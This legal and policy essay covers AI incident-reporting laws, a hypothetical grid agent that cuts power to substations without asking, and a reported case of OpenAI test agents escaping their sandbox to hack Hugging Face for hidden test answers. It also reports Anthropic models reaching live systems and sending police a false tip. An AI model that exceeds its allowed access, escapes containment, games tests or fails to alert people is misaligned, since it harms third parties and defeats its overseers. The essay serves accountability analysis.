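Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a person's death or serious harm to health, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

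The code sets a deadline for reporting each type of harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

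| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What must they publish? | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and redacted audits | Under the code, summaries where necessary |
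| Must they follow their own policy? | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, under the code, and keep risks acceptable |
| How soon must they report an incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Who enforces the main duties? | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
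| What is the maximum penalty for breaking them? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European figures come from "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). If Halden's turnover were €2 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's market access, which may worry a company more than the fine.

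### A 12-hour blackout under each law

Suppose that in March 2028, when all four laws should apply in full, a power company uses an agent built on Halden's newest model to plan work on its grid. The agent is supposed to ask a controller before disconnecting anything. One evening it disconnects three substations without asking, and a city loses power for 12 hours. The outage causes $300 million in losses but no deaths or injuries. Assume that Halden is a large developer that has signed the European code, and that the city is within the territory each law covers.

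In the three states, Halden probably wouldn't have to report the blackout. The losses are far below $1 billion, so the incident does not seem to be a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Halden's critics could argue that a foreseeable billion-dollar risk had materialised in part, but this is a strained reading. The agent may have escaped control, but it did not cause death or bodily injury. Deception would count only if the agent had deceived Halden, not just the power company, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

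This result depends heavily on nobody getting hurt. Halden would have to report the incident if one driver broke an arm at a dark junction and a court accepted that Halden or the power company had lost control of the agent, and that the loss of control caused the injury. A city without traffic lights for 12 hours will probably have at least one such accident.

Halden could face a penalty even if it had nothing to report. If its framework promised to test agents on simulated power grids but Halden skipped the tests, an attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, equal to a third of 1% of the city's losses.

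Whether the two-day European deadline applies depends on the word "irreversible". The blackout was serious, but the power came back. On a literal reading, the deadline would apply only if the agent had also destroyed something, such as a large transformer that takes a year to replace. Halden might still be wrong to wait, because a definition that excluded blackouts where power returned would cover very few of them.

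Official guidance doesn't settle the question for Halden. In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidelines that quote the same definition, but Freshfields, a law firm, explains that they apply only to the Act's rules on high-risk systems and not to the separate reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models. Another passage in the code gives a hint by describing risks that are hard to reverse as ones that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", but it's unclear whether twelve hours of repairs would qualify.

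Even if the disruption was reversible, the blackout probably caused serious harm to property, such as spoiled medicines and damaged machinery, so Halden would have 15 days to report. If the agent had broken into any systems, the five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach might apply. Halden's safest course would be to report within two days, since the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing and lets the company add details later.

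Now suppose the losses are $1.2 billion. The total is above the state laws' threshold, but the laws count only damage to or loss of property. If $500 million of the total is ruined equipment and spoiled stock and the other $700 million is lost business, Halden could argue that the property losses are below the threshold. The laws define property to include "intangible property", but it's unclear whether this covers a shop's lost sales. They expressly exclude falls in the value of shares.

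The agent must also have done one of the three listed things. By disconnecting substations without asking, it arguably evaded the power company's control. If it had asked and a tired controller had approved a bad recommendation, that would have been an ordinary error, and Halden would probably have nothing to report, however large the loss. By the same logic, an ordinary error that killed 60 people might not be reportable in any of the three states.

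If the incident qualifies, Halden has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the 72 hours might not start until Halden has reason to believe that the losses exceed $1 billion, and estimating them may take weeks. A report filed on time could therefore come weeks after the blackout. In Europe, the code has no monetary threshold, so the higher losses would mainly strengthen the case that the harm to property was serious.

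Finally, suppose the losses are $300 million again but four people die when their home ventilators stop. Whether Halden must report no longer depends on the size of the losses. If the deaths resulted from loss of control of the model, the usual state deadlines apply. The laws don't define "loss of control", so Halden could claim that the power company had merely given the agent the wrong permissions. If Halden learned during the blackout that other patients were in immediate danger, it would also have to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

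Because of the deaths, Halden would have at most ten days to report the incident in Europe, whether the agent had escaped control or made an ordinary mistake. The two-day deadline would still apply if the disruption was irreversible.

| Facts | The three states | European code |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million in losses, no deaths or injuries | Probably no report | 2 days if the disruption is irreversible; otherwise probably 15 |
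| $1.2 billion in losses, no deaths or injuries | Report if property losses exceed $1 billion and the agent evaded control | The same, with stronger evidence of serious harm to property |
| $300 million in losses, four deaths | Report if loss of control caused the deaths | 10 days, or 2 if the disruption is irreversible |

These reports would not compensate anyone. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private parties to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The power company and the ventilator patients' families would have to seek compensation under contracts or other law.

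### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois have not yet had an opportunity to enforce their laws. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, though Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, but acknowledged that its wording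 was ambiguous.

The allegation does not prove a violation, and the Midas Project cannot take the case to court itself. The dispute was about what OpenAI meant by a sentence it had written. Although a court would not have to accept OpenAI's interpretation, an ambiguous rule is harder to enforce, which gives companies another reason to write frameworks loosely.

Outsiders can see little of how SB 53 works from day to day. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives both, must publish anonymised overviews of the incidents. These may show how many incidents companies have reported, but probably not which company's model was involved. Employees who assess these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation, so a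 case could begin with evidence that no outsider has seen.

### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so those laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

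The states have continued regardless. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he complained that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois. New York had opened registration for large developers by November, The Paypers reported, so it evidently expected its law to take effect on time. The change of control in Congress may make it less likely to override the state laws without replacing them, but a deal to replace them with a national law remains possible.

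The state laws already allow part of such a deal. All three states can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, though Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable audits. Developers would benefit from sending one report instead of three. If Congress instead cancelled the state laws without replacing them, Halden's framework would become voluntary again in the United States, but Halden would still have to satisfy the AI Act to sell its model in Europe.

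## What happens when a commitment fails?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack is the best-documented case of a leading developer losing control of its own models, although it did not cut off anyone's power or access to their bank account. Several lawsuits now concern what a developer owes the public when it loses control of its models.

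### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking in order to see their full abilities. The agents exploited weaknesses in software meant to keep them off the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to find the hidden answers to their test. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was due to launch publicly on 9 July. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Underhill (2026) in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

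Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a legal complaint alleging that agents OpenAI was testing had reached the internet by 26 May. According to the complaint, OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", but did not try to alert a person.

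Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. None of the people who are supposed to check on OpenAI's models had raised the alarm before Hugging Face did. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted that the agents were its own and called the incident "unprecedented" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

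OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report within weeks, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and published one on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a longer analysis the same day. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, rather than the one or two previously believed. About 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

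OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That left out May and June, when the company could most easily have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own report covers those months and acknowledges that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some employees reportedly knew about the message board but apparently did not tell the executives who handle security incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson said that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

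Hugging Face found limited harm. The agents obtained "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face saw no evidence that they had altered its public models or the software it distributes, though it was still checking whether they had reached customer or partner data. Tampering would have been much worse, because a hospital or utility could have downloaded an altered model and run it in its own systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks OpenAI was lucky that its agents hit another AI company instead of ordinary people.

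Since the attack, OpenAI has set a 30-minute limit for explaining serious alerts and added monitoring that assesses an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that he was surprised the company did not already have such monitoring. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. If that is right, a better-sealed test environment would be only part of the remedy.

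### Anthropic's incidents, and many more

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environments and left them connected. *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), adds that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic found the incidents when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to reread old test transcripts.

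More cases emerged in the autumn. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the state's complaint, and it has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems. Some reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. In another case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys.

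Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) collects press reports of other incidents. A New York Times article from 23 September describes OpenAI models that tried, without prompting, to breach four other targets. A BBC report describes access to an Australian government website, which the complaint calls a healthcare database. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

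Estimates of the total number of incidents vary widely. *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* (The Decoder) reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers, while *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases. The gap is so large that the two figures must measure different things. Many of the cases may be trivial, but an operator cannot tell how many involved systems like its own.

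### Which commitments covered the test?

OpenAI was keeping one of its commitments when the agents escaped their test environment. Its Preparedness Framework calls for testing dangerous capabilities on models that rarely refuse. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that such testing was "totally normal". The risk came from testing more capable models in an environment that failed to contain them.

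The 2023 White House pledge required tests before major public releases, so it covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not a research model that would never go on sale. The testing commitment did not specify how to contain either model during a test. The Seoul pledge required OpenAI to follow its own framework. Before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, that framework requires safeguards against the model acting on its own.

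It is arguable whether that rule applied. OpenAI could argue that testing a model is different from using it, and that it needs test results before choosing safeguards. But it had treated an earlier model as High since February, so it had good reason to expect that a more capable one would also qualify. With 1,200 agents, the testing also seems to have been large-scale use.

The September accord would have covered the incident, but it came afterward. California's duty to report critical safety incidents probably did not apply, since nobody was hurt. The stronger promise suggested for Halden AI is to arrange an outside test before a model can act beyond a sealed environment. Even that might have failed here, because OpenAI thought the environment was sealed well enough.

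### The case brought by LASST

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. LASST sued on its own behalf, not as a class action for a group of victims. It seeks no damages, only an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this seemed to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

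The argument combines three California laws. The state's computer crime law forbids anyone to access a computer "knowingly and without permission", or to cause such access. The Unfair Competition Law lets a private party sue over an unlawful business practice, so LASST can use it to allege a breach of the computer crime law. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

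AB 316 removes only one defense. LASST still has to show knowledge, and it alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The events of early July help LASST, because OpenAI restarted a test two days after finding a compromised system and can hardly say it had no warning. But knowing that agents have misbehaved inside a test is different from knowing that they are about to break into another company. OpenAI could also argue that AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents never accessed LASST's computers.

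LASST must also show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time can count if an organisation spends it responding to the defendant's practice and not preparing to sue. OpenAI will presumably dispute whether briefings about an attack meet that test.

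In its brief public defence, OpenAI calls the attack "a serious incident", says it has acted in response, and calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling has been reported yet.

Hugging Face would have had a much simpler claim, since it owns the computers. But its chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, and Hugging Face has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributes this to "structural reasons". An operator might also hesitate to sue if a developer's agents damaged its systems while it relied on that developer for software and help with the repairs.

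Victims might also be able to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law. Cohen and colleagues argue that disabling safeguards on a model with some connection to the outside world could count as recklessness under the Act. But the provision they rely on still requires someone to access a computer "intentionally", and recklessness applies only to the resulting damage. No court has decided whose intention counts when an AI agent does the hacking.

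### California and the coalition

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state says OpenAI responded with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. On 16 November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

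This suit is closer than LASST's to a claim about broken promises, because it accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its testing. It also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with a community's health or safety and does not require a false statement. Stanciuc does not list a breach of SB 53, the state's AI safety law, among the claims, perhaps because older laws fit the facts better.

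California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has. Anthropic's disclosures support that, but the fact that other developers have the same problem would probably not be a legal defence.

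Four nonprofits had filed a broader suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, with Whitmer among their lawyers. The nonprofits want a judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models, and they quote the companies' executives on the dangers. By the next day, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A judge may well be reluctant to halt an entire industry under a consumer law.

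### The European inquiries

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026) adds that some lawyers think the AI Act exempts research of this kind. The Commission reportedly plans formal investigations for December, which would have to address that argument first.

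The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the model goes on the market. On a plain reading, this exempts OpenAI's research model, which was never going on the market. The exemption fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI had given that model to selected partners in June and was due to release it widely the week of the attack.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This exception may not apply to a test that ended up inside another company's servers, because the Act defines such testing as something a company sets out to do, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a laboratory. The Commission could instead rely on the code of practice, which both companies signed and which requires them to manage serious risks during development. The companies would probably reply that a voluntary code cannot extend the law it is based on.

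The Commission also could not impose fines on developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, three weeks after the attack. If the Commission decides that testing is exempt, the law would cover a model that misbehaves after launch but not a more dangerous one that escapes before launch.

### Four routes from a promise to liability

Most of these cases concern what OpenAI did, and its promises are secondary. A claimant who wants to rely on the promise itself has four main legal options under American law, though the details vary by state.

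| Route | What a claimant must prove | Could someone who lost power or banking use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | The company said something likely to mislead reasonable customers about a matter important to them. In California, a private claimant must also have relied on it and lost money or property | Rarely, unless they also bought something from the developer |
| Misleading investors | The company made an important false statement, knowingly or recklessly, and an investor relied on it and lost money as a result. If the statement was in a share-offering document, the investor need not prove the company's state of mind | Only for losses on shares they own |
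| Breach of contract | A valid contract existed, the claimant kept their side, the company did not, and the claimant lost something | Only if the contracting parties intended to benefit them |
| Negligence | The company owed the claimant a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates | Possibly for injury or damaged property, but usually not for lost money alone |

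#### Deceiving consumers

The law treats a false statement of fact more severely than a failed promise. If Halden announces that an outside laboratory has tested its model on water-plant controllers, and no laboratory has, the statement is false when Halden makes it. If Halden says it will arrange a test and later runs out of time, a claimant normally has to show that Halden never intended to arrange one. A statement such as "Powerful AI must never endanger the water supply" is too vague to count legally as deception.

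A family that loses power has probably never read Halden's safety policy, so it cannot claim to have relied on the policy. Even a customer who did rely on it would get little under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants recover what they paid but not damages for other losses.

This route is therefore mostly useful to governments, which do not have to prove that they lost anything. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and four of the suit's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In late September, the state asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A penalty or such an order could prevent the next incident, but it would not compensate people for losses such as spoiled food.

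#### Misleading investors

Investors can often prove reliance and loss more easily, because they bought shares at a price and can measure how far it fell. In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, so securities lawyers will now compare what it tells investors with what its safety documents say. They look for pairs of statements like the two from November about the automated research threshold, although those two appear consistent.

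A company can protect itself from investors' claims by warning them about the worst risks. The nonprofits' complaint quotes an amended version of Anthropic's filing, which warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to cover. An investor who buys shares after reading that would struggle to claim surprise. The warning does not help a bank customer who owns no shares. It also suggests a limit on all four routes, because winning a claim is of little use if the defendant can't pay.

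#### Breaking a contract

A public pledge is usually not a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return for it. Claimants sometimes argue that an unwritten contract arose anyway. In December 2025, a Californian sued OpenAI after a data breach at one of its suppliers, alleging an "implied contract" to keep users' information safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). He at least had a relationship with the company, whereas most people who drink Fenwick Water's water have none with the developer of its model.

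People outside a contract can occasionally enforce it if the parties meant it to benefit them, but courts are cautious about allowing this for essential services. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a warehouse burned down after a water company failed to maintain the hydrant pressure it had promised the city. New York's highest court would not let the warehouse's owner sue the company. An AI developer two contracts away from the consumer would be even harder to sue.

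Fenwick itself might have a slightly stronger claim. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. If Halden publicly promised 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and Fenwick dismissed its night staff relying on that promise, a court might make Halden pay some of the cost of a sudden withdrawal. Halden's lawyers would point to the terms of service, which probably exclude any other promises.

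#### Negligence, with the policy as evidence

In a negligence case, the promise is evidence of what a careful company would have done. Suppose that, in the version of Halden's blackout in which four people died, Halden had skipped the simulated-grid tests its framework promised. The families could show the framework to a jury and argue that Halden had thought the tests necessary. Courts generally allow this, but a company's own rules do not settle what the law requires, so Halden could argue that it had set itself an unusually high standard.

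The families would also have to prove that the tests would probably have revealed the fault, and that Halden owed them a duty of care. The duty of care is the harder question. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant fell on dark stairs in a shared part of his building during New York City's 1977 blackout. He lost his claim against the power company, Consolidated Edison, even though other cases had already established that it was grossly negligent. His landlord was the company's customer for the shared areas, and the court worried about unlimited liability to everyone in a city.

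Purely financial losses are even harder to recover. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon in Los Angeles drove residents away for months, local businesses sued for their lost trade. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover these losses in negligence. By the same reasoning, a shop that could not take card payments for a day because an AI-assisted patch had crashed its bank would have no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer had been careless.

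A promise can sometimes create the duty as well as supply the evidence. Under a long-standing rule, someone who takes on a task to protect others may have to do it carefully if failing makes the danger worse, or if people relied on them and stopped taking their own precautions. Halden might fall under this rule if it agreed to watch a utility's agents for dangerous behaviour, the utility dismissed its own monitoring staff, and Halden then ignored the alerts. A general announcement that Halden cares about safety would not be enough.

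Plaintiffs can cite even vague assurances in court. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a case about a chatbot's alleged harm to one user, quotes Sam Altman's reply to criticism from a departing safety researcher: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow through. Such a remark could not support a contract claim, but a jury may be less forgiving of a company that acknowledged a problem and then allegedly did nothing about it.

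### Would liability make companies promise less?

If claimants can use a company's promises against it, its lawyers have a reason to remove those promises. Suppose a company called Halden publishes a detailed testing policy and a rival publishes nothing. If both have similar accidents, Halden could face more criticism despite being more careful, because its critics can list every promised test it skipped.

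Removing the threat of liability would probably not lead companies to restore the promises they have dropped, because they began promising less while they faced almost no legal penalty for breaking a promise. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, no court had made an AI developer pay for breaking a safety policy. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, though its lawyers may also have had future lawsuits in mind.

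Silence protects a company from some legal claims more than others. A company that says nothing is safe from deception and contract claims, which depend on a company's statements. Negligence depends mostly on conduct, so a rival with no policy would still have to explain why it skipped a precaution that Halden and others took, and the claimant could use their policies as evidence of ordinary practice. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be "an effective defense" against a charge of recklessness. Under negligence law, a written policy therefore helps a company that follows it, and the main danger is writing one and ignoring it.

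Large developers cannot stay silent in states that require them to publish a safety framework, but they can word it vaguely, as OpenAI's dispute over the wording of its own framework showed. The objection has some force on that point. A regulator that could reject a vague framework would handle this problem better than a court that has to interpret one after an accident.

I would worry more about candour after a failure.

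LASST's complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's technical report and METR's review, so OpenAI helped its opponents by publishing them. But Anthropic looked for its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered might otherwise never have found out. If companies conclude from 2026 that they should investigate quietly and publish little, operators will lose warnings they need.

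American law already offers some protection. Courts generally do not let a claimant use later repairs to prove earlier negligence, so OpenAI's improved monitoring should not count against it. But claimants can usually still use the company's own account of the failure. Federal law gives more protection in aviation, where it bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, though claimants can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. METR has called for independent investigations of the most serious AI incidents, and a similar rule could make developers more willing to cooperate with them.

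## Are voluntary commitments enough?

Lawsuits begin after the damage, and someone who lost power or access to a bank account will rarely recover anything from an AI developer. Legislators and companies are therefore debating what should happen before a model is released. Some would rely on developers' promises, while others want a government to test the most capable models and, in some proposals, to have the power to block their release.

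### The case for letting companies promise

Developers can change voluntary commitments almost as fast as they change their models. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for serious alerts within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, whereas New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature first passed in June 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defended the Biden-era White House pledges on these grounds, calling them "soft law" that officials can create and refine much faster than a statute.

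In a newer example, reported by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made a House task force's proposals obsolete less than two years after it published them. Johnson also blamed a lack of consensus in Congress, which has little to do with how fast AI advances.

Governments also know less about the models than the companies do. President Trump defended the September accord partly for this reason, telling reporters that the models are "very complex" and hard for an outsider to get into. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. That would help against criminals, but there may be nobody to arrest if an AI agent disconnects three substations by mistake, so law enforcement would do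 less about that kind of failure.

Voluntary practices also let developers and legislators find out what works before it becomes law. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, companies tried them, and California made them compulsory for large developers two years later. The same may be happening with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to admit some with "employee-like access", according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. If the evaluators need different powers or skills, legislators can learn that before writing a statute.

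The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favours light regulation, welcomed the accord, with reservations. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

In August, Londoño had already raised questions about the White House's unpublished framework for voluntary testing. Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) quotes two that apply equally to the accord. If nobody publishes the results, how will people know that a model is safe? And if a company makes a false safety claim but still gets the government's approval, can its victims hold it liable?

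Cato does not oppose every law either. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that a federal statute could help consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, also for Cato, Frazier (2026) would reserve new governance for clear market failures and for cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development.

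### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules think there is a clear market failure, because a developer decides how much to spend on safety and other people bear much of the loss if it spends too little. In one version of the fictional Halden AI case, a 12-hour blackout cost a city $300 million, and the maximum state penalty was $1 million. If the simulated-grid tests that Halden skipped would have cost $5 million and delayed its launch by a month, Halden was right to skip them on purely commercial grounds.

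Competition makes this worse because a rival can use the month to win Halden's customers. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making". Duball also cites a New York Times report on company emails showing that OpenAI executives called for faster testing in the months before the Hugging Face attack. The testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

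Pascal overstated the case in calling these measures the "only way" to reduce the risks, because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused its releases without a law requiring either. But both acted after months of embarrassing incidents, and each can reverse its decision when a competitor's launch makes waiting too expensive.

A company can also decline to take part. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September accord. White reports that Anthropic, which had worked with the UK AI Security Institute on earlier models, decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in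 British law, including the lack of a power to halt a deployment.

A law can also fail to cover some companies. The committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The UK could still set conditions for selling a model in its market, as the EU does, but that would not stop someone abroad from publishing a model's weights.

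In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the pact leaves the companies that sign it free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Some companies now want legal requirements. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and describes AI development as a race "being run without rules". Microsoft would probably benefit, because much of the testing would apply to competitors with more advanced models. Still, Microsoft sells AI to hospitals and utilities, so its case for regulation is harder to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding.

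### How electricity standards became binding

The American electricity industry tried voluntary standards for almost four decades. After a major blackout in 1965, utilities formed a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write rules for keeping the grid stable. Most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they did not lose customers by following the rules. That began to change in the 1990s, when wholesale electricity markets opened to competition. In 1997 a panel convened by NERC concluded that the rules had to become mandatory, but Congress did not act.

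On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had violated several voluntary reliability standards, including one that called for returning its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line. Congress authorised binding standards in 2005, and the first took effect in 2007.

This history supports Pascal's point about competition and suggests that legislators may wait for a disaster even when the industry has asked for rules. But it does not support handing the whole job to officials, because NERC still drafts the standards and industry experts vote on them. Compliance used to be voluntary, but a federal regulator now approves the standards or sends them back, and can fine companies that break them.

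NERC had decades of written standards to convert into law, and the equipment they covered changed slowly. Nobody has a comparable set of tests for whether an AI model can take over industrial controllers, and a new test may be too easy within months.

### What the main proposals would change

Congress has several ideas to choose from. Senator Maria Cantwell released principles in October that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

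OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release. It would also require annual independent audits and regular technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. A companion document, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, focuses on cybersecurity and would have governments require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control.

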